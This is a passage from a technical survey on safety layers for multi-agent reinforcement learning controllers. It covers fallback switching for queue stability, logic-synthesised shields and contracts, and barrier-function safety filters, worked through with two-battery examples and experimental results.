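An optional extension by Wigmore and colleagues would also fail in this example. To give an improving controller more room, it raises the threshold after each round of training by $\gamma(1-R)$, where $R$ is the share of steps with an intervention and $\gamma$ scales the increase. The threshold stops rising only when $R$ falls to a chosen minimum. With the idle controller, $R$ stays at about 0.8 wherever the threshold is, so the threshold and the queue would both grow without limit. The proof assumes a finite region, so an adjustable threshold needs an upper limit.

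### Four simulated networks

Wigmore and colleagues tested the method on two simulated base stations and two simulated multi-hop networks. They compared it with MaxWeight or Backpressure and with two learning algorithms that had no fallback, both versions of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy. One version minimised the average backlog directly, and the other, STOP-PPO, used a reward designed to teach stability first and performance later. Each algorithm ran five times on each network, and the researchers never reset the queues.

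| Simulated network | Learning without the fallback | Steps until PPO with the fallback did better than the classical controller |
|---|---|---|
| Base station, 2 users | Average-cost PPO stable in 5 of 5 runs, STOP-PPO in 3 of 5 | About 100,000 |
| Base station, 4 users | Both unstable | About 300,000 |
| 4 nodes, 6 links, 2 traffic classes | Both unstable | About 100,000 |
| 8 nodes, 13 links, 4 traffic classes | Both unstable | About 300,000 |

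The two-user base station was the only network that random decisions could keep stable. An untrained controller acts almost at random, so on the other three networks the queues were growing before it had learned anything. The comparison may be a little unfair to STOP-PPO, because the researchers tuned it only on the two-user network. But it failed in two of five runs even on that network.

With the fallback, the learned controllers had a lower average backlog over the whole run than MaxWeight or Backpressure on all four networks, so the later gains more than made up for the extra backlog during learning. The wait on a live network would depend on how often it makes decisions. 300,000 steps take five minutes at one decision per millisecond, but about five weeks at one every ten seconds.

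The tests were easier than a live network in two ways. Arrivals and link capacities followed fixed probability distributions, whereas real demand changes over the day. In the base-station tests, the software prevented the learned controller from idling when it could have sent a waiting packet, so the behaviour in the one-queue example could not occur.

### What a higher threshold buys

In *RL-QN*, Liu, Xie and Modiano (2020) had already limited learning to a finite region. They estimate how the network behaves inside the region, compute the best policy for it, and use a known stable policy everywhere else. They prove that the gap between the resulting average backlog and the best possible one shrinks almost exponentially as the threshold that bounds the region rises. The proof assumes that the best policy for the region is stable, and shows that the algorithm gradually finds it with high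 probability. A high threshold therefore helps a controller that learns well, but lets a bad one build up a longer queue before the stable policy takes over.

It can also make training harder. Wang and colleagues use the same kind of switch, with Backpressure as the fallback. They train the learned controller by changing its parameters at random and keeping each change that lowers the average cost. They prove that this reaches a policy that small adjustments can barely improve, but their bound on the number of updates grows exponentially with the threshold. The proof also assumes that the exact long-run cost of every trial policy is known, but an operator can only estimate it from a limited period of measurement.

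The switch to the fallback can be gradual. *Performance of NPG in Countable State-Space Average-Cost RL* (2024) describes a version in which the probability of using MaxWeight rises with the queue length. This gives up some performance at long queues in exchange for stability.

### From one controller to several

In the experiments by Wigmore and colleagues, a single central controller observes every queue and link and chooses the actions for the whole network. The experiments therefore test learning on a network, but not with several learned controllers sharing it.

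The stability proof could accommodate several controllers, since it allows any action below the threshold, including any joint action. The layer would have to add up the backlogs and switch all the controllers together. If the switching signal always arrived a fixed number of steps late, the backlog could grow only by a limited amount during the delay, and the proof would still hold as long as the fallback used current queue lengths. The fallback is harder to adapt because MaxWeight at a base station has to compare all the users before choosing one, so it is centralized too.

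Traffic signals avoid this problem because each intersection can apply max-pressure, a version of Backpressure, using only data on nearby traffic. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (Zhu and Tan, 2026) combines two max-pressure rules. One scores each green phase by the number of vehicles that road detectors count, and the other by the travel times of connected vehicles. A learned policy shared by all intersections uses local observations to set each rule's weight.

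Here the learned policy chooses weights rather than signals, so no switch is needed. Zhu and Tan prove strong stability for any weights the policy might choose, even if they differ between intersections and change over time. The demand must be low enough for some permitted signal plan to serve it with capacity to spare. Changing the weights adds at most a bounded amount to the drift inequality, much as the learning region does in the one-queue example. Because roads have finite room, only the queues of vehicles waiting to enter the network could grow without limit.

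On the 45-intersection network of Qinzhou, China, the combination reduced average delay by 15.6% compared with the detector rule alone and by 8.6% compared with the travel-time rule. The learned weighting also reduced delay by about 7% compared with the best fixed weighting. In exchange for the guarantee, the policy can only choose phases that some mix of the two rules would choose.

Independent learners can also keep queues stable without a supervisor if the network has enough spare capacity. *Stability of Decentralized Queueing Networks Beyond Complete Bipartite Cases* (2022) studies queues that each choose a server using a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run does about as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight. If a central controller could stabilise the system, these learners can too once its processing capacity is doubled. In a related model, *Learning in Strategic Queuing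 with Geometric Recharge* (2026) finds that the extra capacity needed depends on the busiest queue. If that queue's arrival rate is $\lambda_{\max}$, total service capacity must exceed total arrivals by a factor of $1/(1-\lambda_{\max})$. For a maximum arrival rate of 0.4 per step, capacity must be about two thirds higher than total arrivals.

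## How does a layer block unsafe actions when safety depends on several agents?

A shield leaves the learned controllers in place and removes only the actions that could lead to breaking a written rule, whereas a fallback takes over a whole controller and sometimes the whole network. The rule must be one that can be broken in a finite time, such as "no queue ever exceeds 1,000 packets", so a shield cannot enforce strong stability.

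### From a written rule to a mask

A synthesis tool computes the shield in advance from the rule and a model of the network with finitely many states and actions. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) write the rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of steps. Its symbol $\Box$ means "at every step from now on", and $\bigcirc$ means "at the next step".

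Take the two batteries again, but let each choose only between 0 and 5 MW. Suppose for the moment that the line can carry one overloaded step but trips after two in a row, and that a battery that starts discharging has to continue for a second step. The rule is then

$$\Box\,\neg(\text{over}\wedge\bigcirc\,\text{over})$$

where "over" is true in any step in which both batteries discharge.

The tool translates this rule into an automaton, a small machine that follows the network step by step and stores only what matters for the rule. It has three states: the last step was normal, the last step was an overload, or the network has already violated the rule. The tool then combines the automaton with the network model. Each battery is either free to choose or committed to a second step, so the network model has four states and the combined model has 12.

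Next, the tool looks for the states from which the shield can always avoid a violation. It starts with all the states in which the rule still holds and keeps deleting those that offer no safe way forward:

$$W_{k+1}=\{x\in W_k:\ \text{some joint action } a \text{ has } \mathrm{Post}(x,a)\subseteq W_k\}$$

$\mathrm{Post}(x,a)$ contains every state that could follow, however unlikely, when the agents take $a$ in state $x$. The model is finite, so the deletions eventually stop. The remaining states form the *winning region*, which is the largest recoverable set any fallback could have in this model.

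For the batteries, eight states satisfy the rule at the start, and the tool deletes one of them. In that state, the line has just carried an overload and both batteries are committed to discharging again.

The tool builds the mask by allowing, in each state, the joint actions that are certain to keep the system inside the winning region. If both batteries are free after a normal step, the mask blocks (5, 5) because the resulting overload, which would not itself break the rule, leads to the deleted state. If A is already in its second step, B may start, because A can stop before the line overloads again. Allowing every such action gives the least restrictive shield possible, which is unique, as Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) point out in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*.

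### Before the choice or after it

A shield can mask unsafe actions before the controller chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Koenighofer et al. (2024) call these pre-shielding and post-shielding in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

Pre-shielding requires a learning algorithm that accepts a mask. Post-shielding works without one, but the designer has to specify what replaces an unsafe action. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, suggest a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action, or the safe action to which the learned controller assigns the highest value. When the dynamics are random, their tool allows actions up to a chosen level of risk, or the least risky ones if every action exceeds that level.

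With several agents, a post-shield also needs a way to choose whose action to replace. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' shield changes as few agents' actions as possible and penalises the agents whose actions it changes. If both batteries propose 5 MW, changing either proposal is enough, so this criterion doesn't determine which one to change.

### What separate masks lose

From here on, any overload breaks the rule and a battery may stop at any step. The only unsafe pair is (5, 5). A central shield that receives both proposals can allow the other three pairs. Separate masks $U_A$ and $U_B$ cannot, because the controllers choose independently and every combination has to be safe:

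$$U_A\times U_B\subseteq\{(0,0),\,(5,0),\,(0,5)\}$$

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses an equivalent example. Suppose each mask allows only the actions that are safe whatever the other agent does. Neither A nor B can then discharge, because the other might do so too. Both batteries stay at 0 MW, and the line carries nothing.

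If B's mask allows only 0 MW, A can safely choose either action. Such a restriction is a guarantee to the other agents, because B's shield enforces it whatever action B's learned controller would otherwise choose.

*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) splits a central shield into local shields for agents that cannot communicate. According to Adalat and colleagues, the algorithm starts from one safe joint action and adds actions to each agent's mask, the set of actions it may take, as long as every combination remains safe. If it starts with batteries A and B both at 0 MW, it could allow A to discharge 5 MW but would then have to forbid B from doing the same. One battery can now discharge, but it may not be the one that would earn more.

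In grid worlds where agents must avoid each other, Melcer (2024) reports no collisions during training or evaluation, compared with thousands during training without a shield. The method works by splitting a central shield, so it still requires the computation needed to build one.

### Central and factored shields

That computation grows exponentially with the number of agents. Suppose each battery has ten charge levels and two possible actions. Two batteries have 100 combined states and 4 joint actions, while ten batteries have 10 billion combined states and 1,024 joint actions. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could compute central shields for two agents on their grid maps, but not for more.

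Their alternative, *factored shields*, divides the map into areas with one shield each. To cross a border, an agent must request to leave one shield and join another. If either shield denies the request, the agent stays where it is. Each shield accounts for cases where a departing agent has to stay. The computation required depends on how many agents one area can hold, so dividing the map into more areas allows more agents overall.

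Without a shield, the agents averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions in evaluation on four maps with two learned controllers. They had no collisions with either a central shield or factored shields. Factoring the shield sometimes reduced performance, which ElSayed-Aly and colleagues attribute partly to delays at borders. On one map, the average reward was 74 with the central shield and 38 with factored shields.

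Factored shields also prevented all collisions over 20,000 training episodes on two navigation tasks with four agents. Without shields, the agents averaged about 207 collisions on one task and 14,419 on the other. On the second task, the unshielded agents earned more reward than the shielded ones despite their collisions.

The researchers also tried to prevent collisions through the reward alone. With independent learners, even large penalties did not reliably eliminate collisions, and on two maps the agents stopped trying to reach their targets.

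Factoring helps when agents affect each other only at close range, but not when two batteries always share a line, because the same shield has to cover both. *Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding (Student Abstract)* proposes shields that merge and split as the state changes, and claims formal safety guarantees. Brorholt and colleagues object that dynamic shields look only a fixed number of steps ahead, so they do not guarantee safety indefinitely.

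### Promises in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues compute a separate shield for each agent, using guarantees about how agents earlier in a fixed order will behave. If B comes first and is guaranteed to stay at 0 MW, the tool deletes B's other action from the model and computes A's shield on what remains. That shield allows A to discharge. The agents don't need to exchange messages at run time because the masks already encode the coordination.

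Each agent $i$ is responsible for keeping the system within a set of states $\phi_i$. Its shield must guarantee $\phi_i$ on a model that assumes agents 1 to $i-1$ meet their own guarantees. If all these shields exist and always leave at least one joint action available, then by the theorem all the guarantees hold together. Ordering the agents prevents circular arguments in which each agent is safe only because the other is.

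One test uses a line of cars that must keep gaps of between 0 and 200 metres. A car in the middle cannot ensure its gap alone, because the car behind could hit it and bring it to a standstill, unable to follow the car in front. Its shield therefore relies on a guarantee that the car behind will not hit it.

The other test is closer to an operational network. Ten simulated chemical production units store material and pass it to each other and to two consumers, whose supply must not run out. Unit 9 cannot guarantee this alone, because its outside supplier cannot always cover the demand on it. Every unit therefore guarantees that its own store will not run empty or overflow. The units nearest the outside suppliers can meet this guarantee without help, and later units rely on the earlier ones. Each unit has nine actions, which gives about 3.5 billion joint actions.

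| Shield | System | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Central | 2 controlled cars, gaps up to 200 m | Less than 3% done after 12 hours |
| Central | 2 controlled cars, gaps up to 50 m | 78 minutes |
| Separate, with promises | 2 controlled cars, gaps up to 50 m | 3 seconds |
| Separate, with promises | 9 controlled cars, gaps up to 200 m | 6.5 seconds |
| Separate, with promises | 10 production units | Less than 1 second |

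Separate shields take so little time to compute partly because the agents are alike. The nine cars all use copies of one shield, and the ten units need only two different shields. A network of varied devices would need more calculations, although each would still involve only the variables that one agent observes.

The effect on performance varied. In the production plant, the shielded agents had a cost of 172, compared with 291 for the best unshielded agents. With the cars, the best unshielded agents had a lower cost than the shielded agents, 16,854 compared with 26,435, because they drove very close together, which risked a crash.

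Brorholt and colleagues trained the shielded agents one at a time, each after the agents it depended on. Each agent therefore learned alongside controllers that no longer changed, which avoids non-stationarity. This order only works if the dependencies contain no loops. The designer also has to find suitable promises, which the researchers call "an art".

### Promises certified together

Some networks contain loops. If two storage units supply each other, each may be able to keep its stock above zero only if the other does too, so neither unit's promise can be checked first. Adalat and colleagues handle this with a *contract* that contains one promise per agent, written in temporal logic, and they check all the promises at once.

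For the batteries, a contract could give the daytime to A and the night to B:

$$\varphi_A=\Box(\text{night}\to a=0),\qquad \varphi_B=\Box(\text{day}\to b=0)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two outputs. This example would also work with promises in a fixed order, but it is simple enough to show how certification works:

1. The tool checks that the promises together imply the global rule. One battery is idle at any time, so (5, 5) cannot occur.
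2. It translates each promise into an automaton and combines all the automata with the network model.
3. It computes the winning region. A state stays in the region only if no promise is already broken there and the agents can have non-empty masks whose every combination leads back into the region.
4. It checks that the starting state lies in the region.

If the contract passes, the tool selects masks for every state in the region, preferring those that leave the agents more actions. By day, A may choose 0 or 5 MW and B may choose only 0, and at night the masks swap. Each agent must also be able to work out its own mask from the name of the active contract and its own observations, which for this contract need only include the time.

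By the soundness theorem, if the network starts in a certified state and every agent chooses from its mask, the state never leaves the winning region, so all the promises and the global rule hold. The proof is by induction over time steps. The starting state is in the region, and the masks allow only joint actions that keep the next state there. The circularity does no harm because the tool has checked every combination of permitted actions, so it never has to assume one promise to prove another.

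Safe masks can still exclude the behaviour with the highest return, so Adalat and colleagues certify a library of contracts before training. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy that obeys the global rule and takes one fixed joint action in each state. If some contract in the library permits every action that $\pi^*$ takes in the states it reaches, the best return under the library equals the return of $\pi^*$.

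The theorem guarantees that a library contains the best safe policy only when one of its contracts permits that policy. It does not establish whether a search will find that contract or whether the agents will learn the policy, and it covers only finite models that the agents observe fully.

During training, a separate algorithm chooses which contract to use. It runs each contract for a block of five or ten episodes, records the average reward, and then selects the contract with the highest

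$$\hat\mu_C+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\log(1+N)}{N_C}}$$

Here $\hat\mu_C$ is the contract's average reward, $N_C$ is the number of blocks it has run, and $N$ is the total for all contracts. Older blocks count less because the controllers keep learning. With a positive $\beta$, the algorithm returns to contracts it has not tried recently. It could learn from the batteries' earnings which one should give way, instead of using the order in which a designer listed them.

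### Six benchmarks

Adalat and colleagues tested the method with learned controllers on six simulated tasks. Five had two agents, and Pressure Plate had three.

| Task | Contracts checked | Contracts certified | Can separate shields enforce the rule without contracts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatland: trains on a single track | 4,097 | 337 | Yes |
| Level-Based Foraging: lifting food together | 4,097 | 390 | Yes |
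| Car Platoon: keeping a safe gap | 12,001 | 22 | Yes |
| RWARE: warehouse robots | 1,369 | 16 | No |
| Connector: routes on a grid | 4,097 | 81 | No |
| Pressure Plate: holding doors open | 2 | 1 | No |

In Pressure Plate, two agents stand on plates to hold doors open while a third runs through the doors to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. If the others might step off their plates at any time, a separate shield has to keep the runner away from the doors. Once the others commit to staying on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, the runner's mask can let it through.

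Separate masks for each agent fail in RWARE and Connector for related reasons. In RWARE, an empty robot must make way for one carrying a requested shelf, but whether its move clears the path depends on what the other robot does in the same step. In Connector, an agent has a reserved route but cannot force another agent off it. If each mask accounts for every action the other agent could take, it may not permit any action.

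Where ordinary separate shields existed, agents using contracts earned more reward than agents using those shields and approached the results of a shielded central controller. On the other three tasks, contracts provided masks that could enforce the rule without central control. The reward evidence is learning curves from three training runs per setting.

The number of agents was small because the certification step works on the state of the whole system, combined with an automaton for every promise, so it faces the same exponential growth as a central shield. Finding the winning region also takes at least as much computation as finding a central one. A single safe joint action already counts as a set of masks with one action each, so the tool has to search for the same states. The method reduces communication at run time but does not reduce the computation needed beforehand.

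In the car tests, Brorholt and colleagues computed shields for nine controlled cars with gaps of up to 200 metres, while Adalat and colleagues used two controlled cars with gaps of up to 20 metres. Using contracts did not materially increase training time, but that comparison excludes the time spent building the library.

### A network that never resets

The guarantee for switching between contracts holds only if every switch happens at the end of an episode, when the simulation returns to a certified starting state, but a live network has no such reset.

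Switching between two contracts can be unsafe even if each is safe by itself. Suppose again that a battery has to discharge for two steps once it starts. Under the current contract, B stays at 0 MW and A has just begun to discharge. If the agents now switch to a contract under which A stays at 0 MW, A cannot comply in the next step because it must keep discharging. B's new mask allows 5 MW, so the line could overload.

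For a rule about individual steps, such as this line limit, an operator could wait until the network's current state lies in the new contract's winning region and then change all the masks at once. The same induction would apply from that moment. However, this requires checking the state of the whole network and coordinating the change, which brings back some of the communication that contracts avoid. The operator could also keep one certified contract in live use and switch contracts only in a simulator.

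### When agents observe different things

Local masks are harder to compute when the agents have different information. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) note in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* that researchers had mostly restricted multi-agent shields to settings where all agents observe the same things. Brorholt and colleagues use local observations, but their shields keep no record of past observations.

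Yang and Yoshida (2026) give each local shield a memory in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. Each shield keeps a list of the situations the whole system could be in, given everything its agent has observed, and allows only the actions permitted in all of them.

Suppose A cannot observe whether the line is rated at 6 MW or, on a hot day, at 4 MW. A may discharge 5 MW only at the higher rating, so its shield allows only 0 MW until an observation rules out the hot day. Now suppose A must also supply a hospital in the normal case. It must then discharge 5 MW in the normal case and 0 MW on a hot day, so no action is acceptable in both. Yang and Yoshida call such an outcome a *shield failure*.

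In tests on small grids, agents had to reach their targets without colliding. Without a shield, 97% of runs with three agents choosing actions at random on a 4-by-4 grid ended in a collision. With the less restrictive of two shields, none did. But when each agent could observe only one cell in every direction, the shield failed in 41% of runs, and the agents reached all their targets in 26%. Letting them observe two cells reduced shield failures to 2% and raised the success rate to 53%.

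A stricter shield never failed, but it often kept the agents from moving. When the agents had a view of one cell, they reached all the targets in only 0.6% of runs with this shield. The researchers also trained two agents on a 3-by-3 grid, where the learned controllers had no collisions or shield failures with either shield.

In these tests, a run could end when the shield had no action available. A power grid or mobile network keeps running when that happens, so its designer would need a fallback and a separate proof that the fallback is safe.

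## How does a layer correct actions, and what if the limits conflict?

A battery can usually discharge at any power up to its maximum, so a list of permitted actions such as 0 and 5 MW suits it poorly. A safety filter works over the whole range and replaces the proposed joint action with the nearest one that meets every limit.

### The nearest safe joint action

If $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ are the outputs that batteries A and B propose, the filter solves

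$$\min_{a,b}\ (a-\hat a)^2+(b-\hat b)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad a+b\le 6,\quad 0\le a\le 5,\quad 0\le b\le 5$$

Suppose A proposes 5 MW and B proposes 4 MW on a line rated for 6 MW. The total is 3 MW too high, so the filter makes the smallest correction by squared distance, which takes 1.5 MW from each and sets A to 3.5 MW and B to 2.5 MW. If the proposals are 5 MW and 0.5 MW, the total of 5.5 MW is within the rating and the filter changes nothing.

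Because the distance is in megawatts, the filter cuts both batteries equally even if A earns twice as much per megawatt. A designer can change this by weighting the two terms. Doubling the weight on A's term gives 4 and 2 MW.

*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) added this kind of correction to a single learned controller. It assumed that at most one limit requires a correction at a time, which reduces the optimisation to a short formula. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* (Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues, 2021) points out that agents that restrict each other usually run into several limits at once, so its filter runs a numerical solver on the joint action instead.

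### Barrier constraints and the model they need

The batteries' outputs determine the line's loading directly. Other quantities, such as frequency, respond to actions only gradually, so the filter has to act before they reach their limits. It does this with the barrier condition that Simplex uses for switching:

$$\min_{u}\ \|u-\hat u\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h_k(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\ \ge\ -\alpha(h_k(x))\ \text{ for every limit }k,\quad u_{\min}\le u\le u_{\max}$$

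Here $\hat u$ contains all the proposals, $f(x)$ describes how the state $x$ would change without control, and $g(x)u$ is the effect of the actions. The left-hand side of the inequality is the rate of change of the barrier function $h_k$. For a given state, the inequality is linear in $u$ and the distance is quadratic, so this is a *quadratic programme*. Standard solvers are fast enough to solve one at every control step.

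With the same $\alpha$ as in the Simplex example, a line carrying 4 MW may gain at most 2 MW per minute. If A proposes to ramp up at 3 MW per minute and B at 2, the filter allows A 1.5 and B 0.5.

To solve the programme, the filter needs the current state, the functions $f$ and $g$, a valid barrier function for every limit, and the range of each actuator. This is a lot to know on a power grid. *Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) presents a filter that keeps frequencies and voltages within their limits by adjusting an existing controller's commands. Voltages follow from power-flow equations that must hold at every instant, so the filter must calculate how each command shifts the balance across the network. It also needs to know the loads and generation it does not control, and how fast they are changing.

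A command to a generator passes through other control equipment before it affects the frequency. The filter therefore also has to restrict the frequency's rate of change, and each further stage adds another derivative. The theory applies only while no device hits a hard limit or switches mode, and devices are most likely to do so in an emergency.

### Filtering without a central computer

The programme needs every proposal in one place. If A and B cannot share theirs, each can have its own filter with a cap of 3 MW. This splits the line limit between them, as Distributed Simplex does. Proposals of 5 and 4 MW become 3 and 3, which fully uses the line. But proposals of 5 and 0.5 MW, which were already safe together, become 3 and 0.5, a loss of 2 MW.

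In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025), two agents each solve the same programme and carry out their own part of the answer. This avoids a central computer, but each agent needs the other's proposal. If the other agent might not cooperate, the filter assumes that agent will take the worst possible action, which would limit battery A to 1 MW.

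### When no action meets every limit

Suppose the voltage at the far end of the line will fall too low unless the batteries deliver at least 7 MW in total. The batteries can meet either this limit or the 6 MW line limit, but no joint action meets both. The programme then has no solution and the filter returns no action, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes.

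This conflict is easy to detect because both limits apply to the same sum, $a+b$. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) groups the limits that restrict the same combination of actions and calculates in advance the states in which the programme has a solution. Albustami and colleagues give an exact test of whether the actuators can satisfy a given limit, but testing each limit separately would miss the conflict because the line limit and the voltage limit would both pass.

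Some designs ensure that the limits can't conflict. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) proves that an input of zero always satisfies all three of its barrier constraints, so its optimisation problem always has a solution. Idling likewise satisfies the line limit, but it falls 7 MW short of what the voltage limit requires.

A conflict can also develop after a start that looked safe. Choi and colleagues simulate three air taxis that start in a state where any two, alone, could avoid a collision. All three try to keep clear, but they still come closer than the safety distance because one aircraft cannot avoid both others at once. The researchers call such states *leaky corners*. Finding them exactly requires a new calculation for all the aircraft together, which quickly becomes too large.

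### Priorities and slack

If the limits conflict, the layer has to break at least one. A designer can rank them in advance, or allow the solver to exceed them at a price. The amount by which it exceeds a limit is called *slack*. With slack $\varepsilon_1$ on the line limit and $\varepsilon_2$ on the voltage limit, the batteries' programme becomes

$$\min\ (a-\hat a)^2+(b-\hat b)^2+\rho_1\varepsilon_1+\rho_2\varepsilon_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad a+b\le 6+\varepsilon_1,\quad a+b\ge 7-\varepsilon_2,\quad \varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2\ge 0$$

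where $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the penalties per megawatt, and each battery still has to stay between 0 and 5 MW. For proposals of 5 and 4 MW, the choices give:

| Rule | Total output | Line limit | Voltage limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line limit has priority | 6 MW | Met | 1 MW short |
| Voltage limit has priority | 7 MW | 1 MW over | Met |
| Large, equal penalties on the slack | 7 MW | 1 MW over | Met |
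| Large, equal penalties on the square of the slack | About 6.5 MW | About 0.5 MW over | About 0.5 MW short |

In the third row, the filter chose 7 MW because the learned controllers proposed 9 MW in total, which is closer to 7 than to 6. If they had proposed 4 MW, the same filter would have chosen 6 MW and broken the voltage limit. With equal penalties, the controllers' proposals therefore determine which limit is broken. Ranking the limits by priority avoids this, but doesn't guarantee that the lower-ranked limit will hold during a conflict. *Decentralized CBF-based Safety Filters for Collision Avoidance of Cooperative Missile Systems* (2025) gives up that guarantee for its less critical limits.

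The form of the penalty matters even when the limits are compatible. With only the line limit and proposals of 5 and 4 MW, a penalty of 100 times the squared slack gives a total of 6.015 MW, slightly over the rating. A higher weight reduces the overload but never eliminates it, so a small slack does not prove that the limits conflict. A penalty proportional to the slack gives exactly 6 MW if its weight is above 3 per megawatt, the rate at which the squared distance is increasing when the correction brings the total down to 6 MW. With a weight below 3, the solution leaves some overload, much as the controllers did when the price of power made the €500 fine worth paying.

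The barrier guarantee for a softened limit holds only while the limit's slack is zero. Albustami and colleagues recover a weaker guarantee by calculating how far the state can exceed the limit if the slack stays below a known bound.

Designers can also keep the limits hard and allow slack in a condition that steers the system back to rest. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) warns that the system then stays within its limits but may fail to settle. This slack can help only if the conflict is between safety and settling, so it doesn't resolve a conflict between the limits themselves, such as 6 against 7 MW.

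Sheebaelhamd and colleagues measured how much slack can help. Three learned controllers moved simulated agents to their targets, and a central filter corrected the joint action to prevent collisions. The filter used neural networks trained on random movements, rather than a physical model, to estimate how each action would affect the limits. In ordinary conditions, the agents never collided, whether the limits were hard or had slack. The researchers then disturbed the agents at random after every step, or started them in unsafe positions.

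| Condition | Episodes affected by a programme without a solution | Reduction in training collisions, hard limits | Reduction in training collisions, slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random disturbances | 56.7% | 42% | 98% |
| Unsafe starting positions | 20.9% | 84% | 98% |

The reductions are relative to learning without a filter. When the hard-limit programme had no solution, the filter could not correct the proposed action, but the version with slack still found the least bad action. According to the paper, filtering did not stop the agents from reaching their targets. With unsafe starts, however, the average total reward was −136 with slack and −94 without a filter, so enforcing safety probably lowered the reward there.

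### Training controllers to stay out of conflicts

Choi and colleagues combine a filter with controllers that learn to avoid leaky corners. They calculate a *conflict range*, the distance beyond which an agent can avoid another whatever that other agent does. They prove that an agent can stay clear of all its neighbours if each pair can avoid a collision by itself and at most one neighbour is inside the conflict range. The agent coordinates with that neighbour, and the rest can keep their distance without its help. The proof covers one agent at a time, so the neighbours might still conflict with one another.

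Training penalises an agent when two or more others are approaching within its conflict range. At run time, the agent finds the neighbour with the lowest barrier value, which marks the most urgent danger. The filter gives that pair priority and corrects the agent's action for it alone. The formal guarantee covers pairs of agents but not larger groups.

In one test, controllers trained with four simulated drones were run with eight, with start and goal positions in two parallel lines. Over 25 episodes, the drones never came closer than the safety distance. Near-collisions made up 9.1% of the recorded data with a method that learns its barrier function without a physical model, and 8.8% with a conventional barrier filter.

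Three real drones also flew through two shared waypoints with the filter on. They finished in 12.95 seconds when their controllers had trained with the filter, and in 25.29 seconds when they had trained without it. The second flight took longer because the filter, though it made only the corrections that safety required, kept one drone away from the others and caused it to miss its first waypoint.

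The air taxi simulations are harder because the aircraft must fly at 30 metres per second or more and so cannot stop. In a scenario with eight aircraft merging into one corridor, near-collisions made up 0.021% of the data, compared with 0.055% for controllers trained without the filter or the penalty. With 16 aircraft at an intersection, the figures were almost the same, at 0.056% and 0.058%. Average travel times fell by about a third in both scenarios, so the method improved efficiency more clearly than safety.

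### A filter inside the learned controller

In *HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025), a learned policy chooses a skill for each vehicle, such as cruising, yielding or changing lane, and a quadratic programme turns that skill into steering and acceleration. The programme can relax the conditions for reaching the desired speed and heading, but not its barrier constraints, so the vehicle gives up the manoeuvre if the two conflict.

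Training also adjusts the weights of the programme and the shape of its barrier constraints, within fixed bounds, so the programme is part of the learned controller rather than a separate supervision layer. While training continues, an operator cannot verify the filter once and then leave it alone.

The researchers tested HMARL-CBF in five simulated road layouts, training with 15 to 40 vehicles. Using this method, 93% to 99% of vehicles reached their destination without crashing or leaving the road, compared with 11% to 85% for the best of the four rival methods in each layout. The comparison favours HMARL-CBF in one respect, because its programme contains a model of the vehicle.

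Further tests measured the contribution of each level separately. When the vehicles chose their skills at random, 65% to 94% still succeeded, but at most 14% did when a controller without barrier constraints replaced the programme. The barrier constraints also needed suitable parameters. With badly chosen fixed parameters, no vehicle succeeded in four of the five layouts.

The safety theorem shows that vehicles remain safe if they satisfy the barrier constraints, but not that they can always satisfy all the constraints at once in dense traffic. The programme also uses a simplified vehicle model, while the simulator has its own physics engine. Either gap could explain some of the remaining failures.

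### A neural network in place of the solver

In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, an extended abstract for the AAMAS conference, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) train the controllers for the task, freeze them, and then train a second neural network to imitate the corrections of a quadratic programme. In live use, the system adds this network's output to the controllers' proposed actions, so it does not need to solve the programme at run time.

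The abstract claims "zero-violation" safety but reports a violation rate of 3.3%, compared with 31% without the correction. A rival method that builds the limits into training had a lower rate, 2.3%, but its agents reached fewer targets (73% compared with 83%). It is also unclear what the violation rate measures, because the abstract defines it as one minus the share of targets reached, which would give 17% for the new method rather than 3.3%.

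A solver that finds a solution has checked it against every limit. The neural network that imitates the original programme does not provide this guarantee. It can produce an action that breaks a limit, and nothing in this design checks the action before the agents carry it out.

All of these experiments involved drones, vehicles or simple simulated agents. They show that filters can work with several learned controllers there, but are only indirect evidence for networks. Correcting only the most urgent pair suits vehicles better than a grid, where ten batteries on the same line share a limit that can't be checked one pair at a time.

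### Correcting, blocking or switching

If the controllers propose 5 MW for battery A and 4 MW for battery B, the filter reduces these to 3.5 and 2.5 MW. This delivers 6 MW in total and keeps the proposed 1 MW difference between the batteries. Idling both batteries would deliver nothing, and a shield that lets each battery output only 0 or 5 MW can deliver 5 MW.

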